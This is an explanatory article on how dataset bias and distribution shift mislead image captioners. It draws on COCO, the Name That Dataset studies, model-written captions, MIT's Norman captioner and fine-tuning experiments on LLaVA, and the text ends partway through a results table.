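# Dataset bias and distribution shift in image captioning

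## How an image captioner works and how its data can mislead it

An image captioner is a model that writes a sentence or paragraph describing a picture. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of images with captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) includes a photograph that Neural Baby Talk, a competitive captioner at the time, captioned "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The photograph shows a woman and a phone but no bench.

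Benches are common in scenes like this, so the caption is plausible in general but false of this picture. Captioners repeatedly make this kind of error when the training corpus is unrepresentative of the world, or when the pictures they are used on differ from those in the corpus.

### From picture to sentence

A captioner has an image encoder, which turns pixels into lists of numbers, and a text decoder, which turns those numbers into words. The decoder works one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, and takes that word as part of its input for the next step, until it produces a special stop word. The probability of a whole caption y for a picture x is the product of these steps:

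p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x)

where y_t is the word at position t. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the human captions in the corpus get as high a probability as possible.

Take a photograph of a dog jumping for a frisbee and the three-word caption "dog catches frisbee", with invented numbers:

- p("dog" | x) = 0.6
- p("catches" | "dog", x) = 0.5
- p("frisbee" | "dog catches", x) = 0.7

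The whole caption has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability of each word depends on the picture and the words before it. If the second word were "chases" for the same picture, the probabilities for the third word would shift, perhaps towards "cat". With the original two words but a picture with a tennis ball, they would shift towards "ball".

If the object is blurred, it could be a frisbee or a stick. Suppose a stick is three times as likely as a frisbee to produce this blur, but in the training captions "dog catches" was followed by "frisbee" nine times as often as by "stick". By Bayes' rule, the odds on "frisbee" are 1/3 × 9, or 3 to 1. A captioner that fitted its training captions perfectly would therefore give "frisbee" a probability of 75%, even though the blur itself is better evidence for a stick. A model's prior is the set of probabilities it would give to words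 before the picture had any influence, and its language prior is the part that comes from which words usually follow one another.

A prior can make a captioner more accurate. Where dogs catch nine frisbees for every stick, "frisbee" is the better guess for a blurred picture. The prior becomes a problem when the captioner is used where that ratio is different.

In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) built an early captioner that trained directly on this formula. Its encoder was a convolutional network, pretrained to classify images, and its decoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from word to word. The decoder received the image only once, before the first word, because feeding it in again at every step gave worse results. The model learned English only from image captions, and it often repeated them. Its top-ranked caption appeared word for word in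 the training set 80% of the time, which Vinyals and colleagues attributed to the small size of that set.

Most captioning is now done with vision-language models (VLMs), large models that take images and text as input and output text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on these models, describes designs that connect image encoders to language models. Flamingo kept a pretrained language model frozen and added layers that give it access to visual features. BLIP-2 put a small module between the encoder and the language model to convert the features into a short series of tokens, the units that a language model processes.

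The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a more recent example. An image encoder produces features, a small network called the merger combines each 2 × 2 block of features into one token, and a pretrained language model processes these tokens along with the text. The first stage of training trains only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens. Later stages train all three parts together on roughly two trillion more tokens, some of them plain text.

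The formula still applies despite these changes. Vo writes the same product with visual tokens in place of x, but the source of the prior has changed. A VLM's decoder learns from a vast amount of text before it receives any images, so skewed associations can now come from text that had no images attached.

### Where the captions come from

COCO Captions was the standard corpus for years, and *From Show to Tell*, a 2021 survey of the field, still named COCO as the most commonly used captioning dataset. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) described how it was made. The images came from searches of Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for pairs of 80 object categories and for various types of scene. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then wrote five captions for each image, producing 413,915 captions for the 82,783 training images. The workers were told to describe all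 the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, and to leave out proper names, unimportant details and guesses about what had happened before or might happen next.

These choices were sensible, and they shaped what a model could learn. Searching for pairs of objects favours pictures in which listed objects appear together. A captioner trained on the resulting dataset will write "a man" for a head of state, because the workers who wrote the captions were not allowed to name people.

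Crowd work is expensive, so larger corpora rely on alt-text, the text that a web page stores alongside an image for people who cannot see it. Alt-text is plentiful, but much of it does not describe anything. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two caption sources. Captions in CC-3M, which was scraped from the web, average 9.8 words, and one sample reads "front panel bracket cover for suzuki". Captions in PixMo-Cap average 169 words, because its makers asked people to talk about each image for 60 to 90 seconds and then transcribed the recordings. A model trained on the web captions learns what sellers and site owners type next to pictures, which is only partly description.

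Many developers now use another model to write the captions. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team fine-tuned an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to write fuller captions from web images and their original text, covering attributes, layout and context. The team then compared the new captions to remove duplicates, and clustered the images to find sparsely covered kinds and add more of them. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes another training recipe that uses captions from a general version of the same 32B model, but its image encoder trains first on the original alt-text.

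Model-written captions get rid of the Suzuki bracket, but they also pass one captioner's tendencies on to the captioners trained on them, and two separate projects that use the same model could miss the same things. Removing duplicates by caption can also discard distinct pictures, because two pictures get matching captions if the captioning model overlooks the difference between them.

### Dataset bias and distribution shift

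Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a corpus and the part of the world it is meant to represent. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, describe a common source of it, sample selection bias, as a systematic flaw in collecting or labelling data that makes some examples more likely to be included than others. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish this shift from its causes, since it can result from a biased sample or from a change in the world after a fair sample was taken.

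These definitions concern classifiers, which choose one label y for each input x. They apply well enough to captioning if y is the caption, or the subject that the caption names.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of images, p(x), differs between training and use, while p(y | x), the right description of any given image, stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. A captioner might train on well-framed Flickr photographs and then be used on dim close-ups from a phone. A mug should still be described as a mug, but the corpus held few dim close-ups, so training did little to determine what the model writes about them. Making models larger has not removed the problem. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under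 Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports tests of multimodal language models on images with increasing amounts of blur or frost, and on text with typing errors or swapped synonyms. The models did worse as the disturbance grew stronger, including when image and text were disturbed together.

**Label shift, or prior shift, is a change in how often each subject appears.** Here p(y) changes, while p(x | y), the way each subject looks, stays the same. If the captioner from the blurred frisbee example is moved to a park where dogs catch sticks as often as frisbees, the correct odds for the same blur become 3 to 1 for the stick. The captioner still uses the old frequencies, so it gives 3 to 1 for the frisbee. It still interprets the visual evidence correctly and may do well on a sharp picture. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the related sub-population shift, in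 which the data consist of the same groups before and after but in different proportions.

**Concept shift** occurs when the right description of the same picture changes, so p(y | x) itself is different. D2L's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so an identical can needs a different word in different places. In captioning, the change often comes from the purpose of the caption. Under COCO's rules, "a man in a suit speaks into a microphone" is a good caption for a press photograph, but it is nearly useless to a newspaper archive, which needs the man's name. More pictures with COCO-style captions would not help, because the archive needs captions that include names.

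Real cases mix these kinds of shift. Vinyals and colleagues tested on SBU, a corpus of a million Flickr photographs with the captions their owners wrote when uploading them. They measured BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of a caption's words that also occur in the human captions. A model trained on SBU scored 28, and a model trained on COCO scored 16. Both corpora came from Flickr, so the website does not explain the gap. The subjects probably differ, since COCO's makers searched for particular objects, but concept shift likely accounts for a good part of the drop, because an owner writing about a holiday and a paid worker following seven instructions will caption the same beach photograph differently. The two effects cannot be separated from the score alone. Moreno-Torres and colleagues described cases where p(x) and p(y | x) both change as impossible to solve at the time.

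All of these shifts cause systematic errors. If two captioners each get 50 out of 1,000 test pictures wrong, they can still differ in how predictable their mistakes are. One captioner's mistakes may be scattered, so that knowing about one doesn't help predict the next. The other's may all be on pictures of people in wheelchairs, which it describes as people on bicycles. A user who photographs people in wheelchairs will then get a wrong caption nearly every time. More training data usually reduces scattered errors, but it reinforces systematic ones if it comes from the same skewed source.

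### Why the usual scores miss it

Developers have mostly judged captioners by comparing their output with reference captions, which people wrote for the test pictures. CIDEr, a widely used score, compares the runs of one to four words in the generated caption with those in each reference and averages the similarities. A run gets more weight if it recurs in the references for that picture and less if it is common across the whole collection, so "broccoli" counts for more than "a plate of". SPICE converts the captions into scene graphs, which record objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and compares the graphs.

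Neither CIDEr nor SPICE takes the picture as an input, and both depend on the style and quality of the reference captions, as Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) note in their survey, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*. The survey also compiles results on how well each metric agrees with human judges. On expert ratings of captions for Flickr pictures, where 100 would be perfect agreement in ranking, CIDEr reached 43.9 and SPICE 44.9. The best metric that uses the picture reached 58.4.

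The caption that wrongly mentions a bench got a CIDEr score of 0.87, while another captioner's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", got 0.54. The false caption also scored higher on SPICE, by 0.22 to 0.13, though the true one scored slightly higher on METEOR, an older word-matching metric. Rohrbach and colleagues designed a metric called CHAIR to count the objects that a caption mentions but the picture doesn't contain. Vinyals and colleagues had already run into a similar problem. On COCO, their model scored higher than human captions on a stricter version of BLEU, 27.7 to 21.7, but when people rated captions for Flickr pictures on a scale from 1 to 4, the model averaged 2.37 and the human captions 3.89.

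Even with a better metric, the source of the test images would still be a problem. COCO's training and test images came from the same collection, and workers described them under the same instructions. Chen and colleagues kept the test captions private, which guards against tuning a model to the answers but not against a skew shared by the training and test images. If nine in ten training images of a dog catching something show a frisbee, then about nine in ten such test images do too, and a captioner that writes "frisbee" every time gets a higher score for repeating the bias because it is right on about 90% of them.

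D2L describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

A test set from another source can expose this kind of problem, and Vinyals and colleagues tried this with the Flickr8k, Flickr30k and COCO datasets. One group made both Flickr datasets and labelled them similarly, and training on the larger Flickr30k instead of Flickr8k raised the score by 4 BLEU points. COCO is about five times larger than Flickr30k, but its makers collected it differently. Although the same model set records on COCO's own test images, training on COCO lowered scores on the Flickr images by 10 points.

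## Measuring the skew of a training corpus

Vinyals and colleagues found the mismatch between COCO and the Flickr datasets by training a captioner on one and scoring it on the other. Researchers can also look for such differences directly in the pictures and captions, before training a captioner. These measurements take little effort but are easy to misread, and researchers still disagree about what the best-known one measures.

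### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, compared datasets with each other because the ideal comparison, with the visual world, would require a sample of that world, which would be another dataset and could also be biased. If two datasets were both fair samples of the same world, no one could tell from a picture which of them it came from.

They called the experiment "Name That Dataset", and it goes like this:

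1. Take the same number of pictures from each corpus and label every picture with the name of its corpus.
2. Set some of the pictures aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to name the corpus from a single picture.
4. Compare its accuracy on the test pictures with chance, which is 1/K for K corpora.

Torralba and Efros trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries, to identify which of 12 datasets a picture came from. With 1,000 training pictures from each dataset, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training pictures.

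Some of these differences were expected, because one dataset was meant to show city streets and another single objects. To control for that, Torralba and Efros repeated the experiment using only cars cropped from the images in five datasets. The classifier still identified the source dataset 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 favoured cars seen from the side, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars. The differences also made classifiers worse at recognising cars in other datasets. When trained on one of six datasets, they had an average precision of 53.4% on new pictures from that dataset and 27.5% on pictures from the other five.

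An earlier experiment used small datasets to test whether a model could tell which one a picture came from. Liu and He (2024) repeated it in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with three corpora designed to be large and varied: YFCC (100 million Flickr pictures), CC (12 million pictures with text from the web) and DataComp (a billion such pairs). They trained a modern neural network on a million pictures from each, and it identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. They then tested all 20 combinations of three corpora from a set of six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them.

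A control experiment makes it unlikely that the method produces high scores even when the corpora don't differ. Liu and He drew three pretend corpora at random from YFCC alone. The network could memorise which set each training picture belonged to, as long as there weren't too many pictures, but it did no better than chance on new ones.

In the same work, twenty machine learning researchers tried the task on YFCC, CC and DataComp, with as much time as they liked to browse labelled examples, and averaged 45.4%. A network with 7,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the usual number, got 72.4%.

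### Content or resolution?

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, took that gap as a warning. If naming the corpus depended on understanding the picture's content, people should have beaten a network with 7,000 parameters, but they scored 27 points lower. The network was probably using something that people don't notice, which Saleknia and Sabokrou think was mostly resolution.

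DataComp dominates among images about 100 pixels across, while CC is the most common of the three datasets around 640 pixels. The networks in Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiments take images of 224 × 224 pixels, so every image must be resized first. Enlarging a small image fills in new pixels from their neighbours, which makes it smooth, whereas a large image stays sharp when it shrinks. Each resized image therefore keeps a trace of its original size.

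To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated textures that contained no objects or scenes, and gave them to three networks that had learned to identify which corpus a real picture came from. Of 1,000 textures at 100 × 100 pixels, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 × 640 pixels, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. Shrinking every picture to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224 cut accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. Saleknia and Sabokrou also shrank each picture, enlarged it again, and kept only the difference between this copy and the original. Networks trained on these differences reached 88–89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the pictures themselves.

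The texture test is the most convincing of the three. It shows that the networks use resolution, but not how much they rely on it when a picture also has recognizable content, such as a beach. The other two tests are less clear. Shrinking a picture to 112 × 112 destroys real detail along with any resizing traces. The difference between a picture and its blurred copy consists largely of edges, so it still contains the outlines of objects, which can help identify a corpus. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained a network on object outlines alone, and it correctly identified which of the same three corpora a picture came from 73.2% of the time.

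Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried to measure content separately from resolution. They treat a picture as a pair (S, N), where S is its content and N is everything incidental, such as resolution or file compression. A classifier trained to predict which corpus a picture came from will use whatever helps, from S or from N. They wanted to know how well S alone predicts the corpus, but nobody can observe S alone, so they used features from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, as a stand-in. DINOv2 was trained to give the same features to different crops and recolourings of one picture, which should make it less sensitive to resolution.

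Saleknia and Sabokrou compressed each picture's features to 20 numbers and used the k-means algorithm to sort the pictures into three groups, without any information about which corpus each came from. They then matched groups to corpora in the way that gave the most agreement, which was 46.95%. The same method recovered the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures, with 81.80% accuracy. A larger version of DINOv2 raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 96.43% but left the result for the three corpora at about 46%. Saleknia and Sabokrou call the result for the corpora near chance and conclude that earlier work greatly overstated how much the corpora differ in content.

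An accuracy of 46.95% can reflect a substantial skew, so "near chance" understates it. Suppose each of three corpora has a different main theme that fills 47% of its pictures, and the main themes of the other two split the remaining 53% equally. Sorting the pictures by theme would identify the right corpus 47% of the time, but each theme would be about 1.8 times as common in its own corpus as in either of the others. That would be a substantial skew because a captioner gets its prior from frequencies like these. This example is hypothetical, but Saleknia and Sabokrou found real themes in the correctly grouped pictures. CC's were mostly people, indoor scenes and clothing, DataComp's were product shots, and YFCC's were landscapes, streets and vehicles.

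Clustering also picks up only the broadest differences. If one corpus showed wheelchair users in 3% of its pictures and another in none, three groups would be too coarse to show the difference. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten groups and found no better match with the corpora, but ten is still coarse.

DINOv2's features bring further limits:

- The network learned to treat a close-up of a paw and a wide shot of the whole dog alike. Differences in framing therefore tend to disappear from the measurement, although a captioner that trained on wide shots may do badly on close-ups.
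- It learned from a particular collection of 142 million web pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that it may miss concepts that are rare there.
- It doesn't fully discard resolution. They made sharper, larger copies of DataComp pictures with unchanged content, and a simple classifier on DINOv2's features could tell originals from copies 76.61% of the time, against 50% by chance. Clustering the same features gave 50.01%.

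The last of these makes another of their results hard to interpret. A simple classifier trained on DINOv2's features with corpus labels identified the correct corpus (YFCC, CC or DataComp) 66.91% of the time, 20 percentage points more than clustering. The difference could come from content that clustering missed, information about resolution that remained in DINOv2's features, or both.

Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence on content. They replaced each picture with something that carried less information, then trained a new classifier to identify which corpus the picture came from. In one test, they replaced the pictures with captions written by LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, and gave a text classifier only those captions.

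| What the classifier received | Accuracy (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| The original picture | 82.0% |
| A map assigning each pixel to one of 150 kinds of thing | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the picture | 66.1% |
| One sentence describing the picture | 63.8% |
| Boxes with the names of the objects in them | 61.9% |
| A flat patch of the picture's average colour | 48.5% |

The captions matter most here because text has no resolution. A captioner might describe a blurry picture differently, so captions could still carry a little information about resolution, but it is hard to believe that this accounts for 30 points above chance. The last row supports Saleknia and Sabokrou's warning. A classifier given only the average colour did slightly better than people who saw the whole picture, partly because YFCC's pictures are darker.

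The corpora differ enough in content for content alone to identify the source perhaps two thirds of the time. Liu and He got a similar figure, 68.4%, when they reduced all the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, which should remove most of the fine detail that carries resizing traces. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two experiments used different kinds of input and classifier. The remaining points up to 84.7% could come from resolution, compression, colour or visual detail that captions leave out, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

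Resolution may also cause errors, even though it isn't part of an image's content. In *Name that manufacturer*, Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues (2020) showed that a small network could identify which of two companies had made a CT scanner from its head images about 98% of the time. They then trained models on one company's scans to detect artificial tumours. On a task of medium difficulty, models trained on General Electric scans were right on 92.5% of new General Electric scans and 70.0% of Siemens scans. Models trained on Siemens scans had no such loss on General Electric scans, so a signature of this kind can cause errors but doesn't always do so.

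A low score wouldn't prove that a corpus is sound, either. Two corpora that leave out wheelchair users will look alike in this respect, and a captioner trained on either will describe pictures of them poorly. For a particular use, comparing the training pictures with pictures from that use is more informative, and the same kind of classifier can do this.

### Counting themes

A classifier's accuracy shows that two corpora differ but not how, so the next step is to count the pictures or captions about each theme. Dividing a theme's count by the total gives its share, which estimates p(y), the quantity that changes under label shift.

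To measure skew, Zeng and colleagues ran object recognisers over the pictures and counted, for each kind of object, how many of the pictures containing it came from each corpus. They also gave a simple classifier only a list of the objects in each picture. Using ImageNet's object classes, it identified the corpus 52.0% of the time. Traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles pointed to YFCC, while dolls, rings and vases pointed to CC or DataComp.

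Counting objects requires a list of objects. To find themes without one, Zeng and colleagues used a topic model, which identifies sets of words that tend to occur in the same captions. They set the number of topics to five for each corpus. Three of YFCC's five were about outdoor scenes, and both CC and DataComp had topics that included "logo" and "design".

How the pictures were collected explains much of this. Flickr users upload landscapes and social occasions, and web pages are full of advertisements and graphics. DataComp's makers kept pictures that resembled those in ImageNet, which probably explains why it has the fewest different objects per picture. They also kept pictures that scored well on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match, and Zeng and colleagues think this favoured pictures with writing in them. If they are right, the filters passed their own biases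 on to the corpus.

Object counts give developers useful information that is easy to get, but they leave a lot out. A recogniser counts only the kinds of object on its list, and the one with the longest list in Zeng and colleagues' work could identify 1,203. Counting words instead is complicated by people using different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn", an example from Torralba and Efros.

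The share of pictures that show an object can also differ from the share of captions that mention it. If wheelchairs appear in 2% of the pictures but only 0.5% of the captions, a captioner will learn to leave most of them out, and finding this gap requires both counts. Such gaps are likely in COCO because workers had instructions to skip unimportant details, and each worker had to decide which details were unimportant.

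Counting how often each theme appears doesn't capture how things look. Two corpora could have the same share of cars, even if one has only side views and the other only racing cars. Counting themes separately also hides which of them appear together. A corpus might have reasonable numbers of dogs, frisbees and sticks, and still show a frisbee in nine out of ten pictures of a dog catching something.

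Even a complete count wouldn't establish what share of the corpus each category should have. Some developers respond by aiming for equal numbers in each category. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, compare this to quota sampling in surveys, where interviewers fill a quota for each group but don't choose people at random within it. Such a sample can match the population on every variable the designers controlled and still differ badly from it on others. For example, a corpus with equal numbers of kitchen photos from every continent might still show only tidy kitchens in daylight.

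### Captions written by models

Zeng and colleagues looked for topics in captions written by LLaVA, so strictly speaking they measured what LLaVA mentions. The same is true of measuring a training corpus whose captions came from an older model, as with Qwen3-VL. Here, the teacher is the model that writes the captions, and the student is the model that learns from them.

We can expect the student to inherit the teacher's errors. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the teacher writes caption y for picture x. The student is trained to give the teacher's captions a high probability, so it does best on average when its own p(y | x) equals q(y | x), including where the teacher is wrong.

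In the blurred frisbee example, the original captioner gave "frisbee" a probability of 75%. In a park where dogs catch sticks as often as frisbees, the correct probability for the same blur is 25%. A developer might try to fix the imbalance by collecting thousands of new pictures from this park and having the original captioner write the captions. The captioner will write "frisbee" for 75% of the blurred pictures if it picks words according to their probabilities, and for all of them if it always picks the most probable word. A student trained on the new pictures will still overuse "frisbee", because it learns its words from these captions.

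Real student models don't fit their training data perfectly, and most also learn from human captions and plain text. So this argument is a reason to expect errors to pass on to them, but it doesn't establish how many will.

Style is the kind of skew that researchers have measured well. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had four models caption the same 10,000 pictures: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o (all three since superseded), and Qwen3-VL. Each model wrote three captions per picture, from a brief description to a list of everything visible. In a version of the Name That Dataset test for captions, a text classifier identified the model that had written a caption 99.53% of the time, against 25% by chance.

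Tao and colleagues then altered the captions to find out which features revealed the model that wrote them. They left out Qwen3-VL this time, so chance accuracy was 33.3%. Shuffling the words barely changed accuracy (99.42%), while shuffling the letters reduced it to about chance. When another model paraphrased the captions, the classifier still identified the original model 95.6–97.9% of the time. With only a list of keywords from each caption, accuracy was 92.86%.

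The keyword result suggests that the models differ in what they mention as well as in how they phrase it. Claude often wrote about lighting and Gemini about camera angles. Gemini also used about five basic colour words per caption, compared with two for GPT-4o.

None of this shows that the captions were wrong. "Seen from a slightly low angle" and "the lighting suggests late afternoon" can both be true of the same picture. The classifier detects a habit of description, and a student model that learns it might still be perfectly accurate. The student might also mention colours less often than its users would like, but that is a milder problem than describing objects that aren't in the picture.

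Tao and colleagues didn't train any captioners on these captions. They gave the captions to existing image generators, and a classifier that looked at the resulting pictures could identify the captioning model at best 49.85% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. This doesn't show that captioners trained on the captions would fail to pick up their habits, because the generators were following the captions, not learning from them. Training does pass on identifiable features of a corpus, at least in image generators. When Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each of YFCC, CC and DataComp, a classifier could tell which corpus a generated picture's model had trained on 77.6% of the time.

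To test directly whether a student model learns a captioner's factual errors, researchers could train two otherwise identical students on the same pictures, one with captions containing a known type of error and one with those errors corrected, and compare how often each student makes that error on new pictures. Such tests are hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026, but some related facts are available.

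Teacher models have characteristic errors. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) reports that LLaVA 1.6 tended to get colours and specific features wrong, while Share-Captioner had more trouble with colours and spatial relations. One caption said that some envelopes were "likely for mailing purposes", which the paper attributes to how often envelopes and mailing occur together in language models' training text.

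The choice of teacher also greatly affects how many errors enter the corpus. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compares a new captioner with the one behind Recap-DataComp-1B, a public corpus of model-written captions. On the same pictures, the new captioner's share of captions without invented content was 43.6 percentage points higher. That figure doesn't measure what a student would learn from either set of captions.

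*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) comes closer because it reports how models performed after training. Its developers replaced user-written video captions with captions from an in-house model. The trained models became better at matching videos with text but worse at classifying videos. The developers hypothesized that the cause was another fault of style, repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the captions. They removed the repetition by having a small language model rewrite the captions. But a language model that receives only the caption can't check it against the video, so this kind of rewriting can't be relied on to remove mentions of objects that aren't in the video.

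## Captioners that see one theme in every picture

YFCC, CC and DataComp each cover many subjects, though in different proportions. In 2018, Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab trained a captioner on captions about only one subject, people dying. They called it Norman, after Norman Bates, the murderer in Hitchcock's *Psycho*.

### Norman

The captions came from r/watchpeopledie, a Reddit forum where users posted videos of people dying. The project's own page, MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, does not name the forum, but Motherboard's *We Asked MIT Researchers Why They Made a 'Psychotic AI'* (2018) does. The researchers chose the forum because its captions explain in detail how someone dies.

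They tested Norman on inkblots like those in the Rorschach test, in which psychologists ask people what they see in a meaningless blot. For comparison, they gave the same inkblots to a captioner trained on COCO. Kessler's *MIT Scientists Create 'Psychopath' AI Named Norman* (2018) quotes the first two pairs of captions below, and Live Science's *Meet 'Norman,' the Darkest, Most Disturbed AI the World Has Ever Seen* (2018) includes the third. Each row is one inkblot.

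| COCO-trained captioner | Norman |
|---|---|
| "a black and white photo of a small bird" | "man gets pulled into dough machine" |
| "a person is holding an umbrella in the air" | "man is shot dead in front of his screaming wife" |
| "a close-up of a wedding cake on a table" | "man killed by speeding driver" |

Kessler also wrote that the researchers had exposed Norman to a continuous stream of gruesome images. That contradicts the project's note on the Association of American Universities page *Meet Norman, the World's First Psychopath AI*. According to the note, the team had ethical concerns about using pictures of real deaths, so it took only the captions from Reddit and matched them with randomly generated inkblots.

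If captions were matched to inkblots at random, a caption about a dough machine was no more likely to go with one inkblot than with another. Norman could learn only a prior over captions, and nothing about what things look like. An image encoder already trained on ordinary photographs wouldn't help, because nothing in the pairs connects its features to the right words. Norman did give different captions for different inkblots, but we can't learn anything about the inkblots from those differences, which could come from chance pairings that the network memorised or from randomness in how it picked words.

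### How the prior takes over

Bayes' rule shows how much a prior matters when the pictures do carry information. Let y be the subject of a caption and x the picture. Then

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

where p(y) is the subject's share of the training corpus and p(x | y) is the probability of this picture if y is its subject. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the missing factor is the same for every subject. In Norman's case the pictures and captions were independent, so p(x | y) is also the same for every subject, and p(y | x) is simply p(y).

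Now take a captioner that trained on real pictures, 95% of them on one theme. To compare the theme with everything else, divide one version of the rule by the other:

p(theme | x) / p(other | x) = [p(x | theme) / p(x | other)] × [p(theme) / p(other)]

The last factor, the prior odds for the theme, is 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the evidence in a picture favours another subject by 10 to 1, the theme is still more likely, with odds of 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 66%. The other subject becomes more likely only when the evidence favours it by more than 19 to 1. At 100 to 1, its probability is about 84%.

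If one theme makes up 95% of the training corpus, an inkblot that fits every subject equally well leaves the theme's probability at 95%. A captioner that always picks the most probable subject will then choose the theme for every inkblot, so the theme's share rises from 95% in the corpus to 100% in the output. For the captioner to choose another subject, the evidence in the picture must favour that subject over the theme by more than 19 to 1 if it makes up the whole remaining 5%, or by more than 95 to 1 if it is one of five subjects at 1% each.

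A sharp photograph can easily override a captioner's strong prior toward one theme, so the prior causes most of its errors on pictures that are blurred, unusual or ambiguous. A real scene can also mislead a captioner by suggesting an object that isn't there, such as sheep in an empty field, and some VLMs will describe an image that nobody supplied.

A subject that is absent from the corpus has p(y) = 0, so its product is zero however well it fits the picture. Real networks seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but training lowers the probability of captions that never occur, and a captioner can't write a word that is missing from its vocabulary. The captioner therefore picks the best-fitting subject among those in the corpus.

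Under label shift only p(y) changes, so there is a simple correction, which is to divide out the old prior and multiply by the new one:

p_use(y | x) ∝ p_train(y | x) × p_use(y) / p_train(y)

Suppose the captioner gives the theme a probability of 80% for some picture, but only 10% of the pictures in use have the theme. The theme's new weight is 0.80 × 0.10/0.95 = 0.084, and the weight of everything else is 0.20 × 0.90/0.05 = 3.6. Rescaling the two weights to add up to 1 gives the theme a probability of 2.3%.

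This correction requires knowing both priors, and it magnifies errors. In the example, any error in the 0.20 is multiplied by 18. The correction also can't restore a subject that never appears in the training data.

The researchers told Motherboard that enough positive content could rehabilitate Norman. But if they matched cheerful captions with random inkblots, they would only replace one prior with another, and Norman would describe weddings instead of deaths with no more basis in the picture. They also had a better idea, to ask visitors to the website what they saw in ten inkblots and retrain Norman on the answers. This is better because each answer would at least describe a particular inkblot.

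### Data or algorithm?

MIT Media Lab argues that when people call an algorithm biased, "the culprit is often not the algorithm itself, but the biased data". Norman is weak evidence for this because the project showed a handful of captions but published no measurement, such as an error rate over a fixed set of inkblots. It was a demonstration, launched on April Fools' Day. *Norman* (2018), on Iyad Rahwan's website, gives the project's aim as stimulating public awareness and discussion, which it did well.

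Rahwan's website calls the COCO-trained captioner "healthy", but that captioner also described things that were not in the inkblots. Its captions mentioned birds, an umbrella and a wedding cake. COCO's makers had searched for images of birds, umbrellas and cakes, among other objects. Both captioners described meaningless pictures as if they showed what was in their training data, and we notice this more with Norman because its training data is horrible.

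The outputs fit the claim that the corpus determines *which* wrong caption comes out, but they don't rule out the algorithm as a contributing cause. Both captioners produced a confident description when the picture supported none, and a designer could have given them the option of reporting that nothing was recognisable. To measure the algorithm's contribution, researchers have to keep the data fixed and change how the model learns from it. Experiments on VLMs have done this, and the results differ enormously.

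### Fine-tuning on one narrow dataset

Developers rarely train a VLM from scratch on one subject, but they often fine-tune one, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaVA, an open VLM, on one of four collections of labelled pictures and then tested it on all four. One collection, MNIST, contains handwritten digits, and the other three contain photographs of objects and animals. The researchers listed the possible labels in the question, asked the model to choose one, and used GPT-3.5 to check whether each answer was right.

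These are the percentages of correct answers for the smaller LLaVA after three passes through the fine-tuning data:

| Fine-tuned on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 56.96 | 56.71 | 34.53 | 14.12 |
| MNIST | 99.71 | 7.03 | 1.55 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.80 | 94.59 | 3.06 | 17.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.26 | 2.47 | 92.15 | 14.14 |
| miniImagenet | 0.24 | 4.41 | 5.14 | 95.34 |

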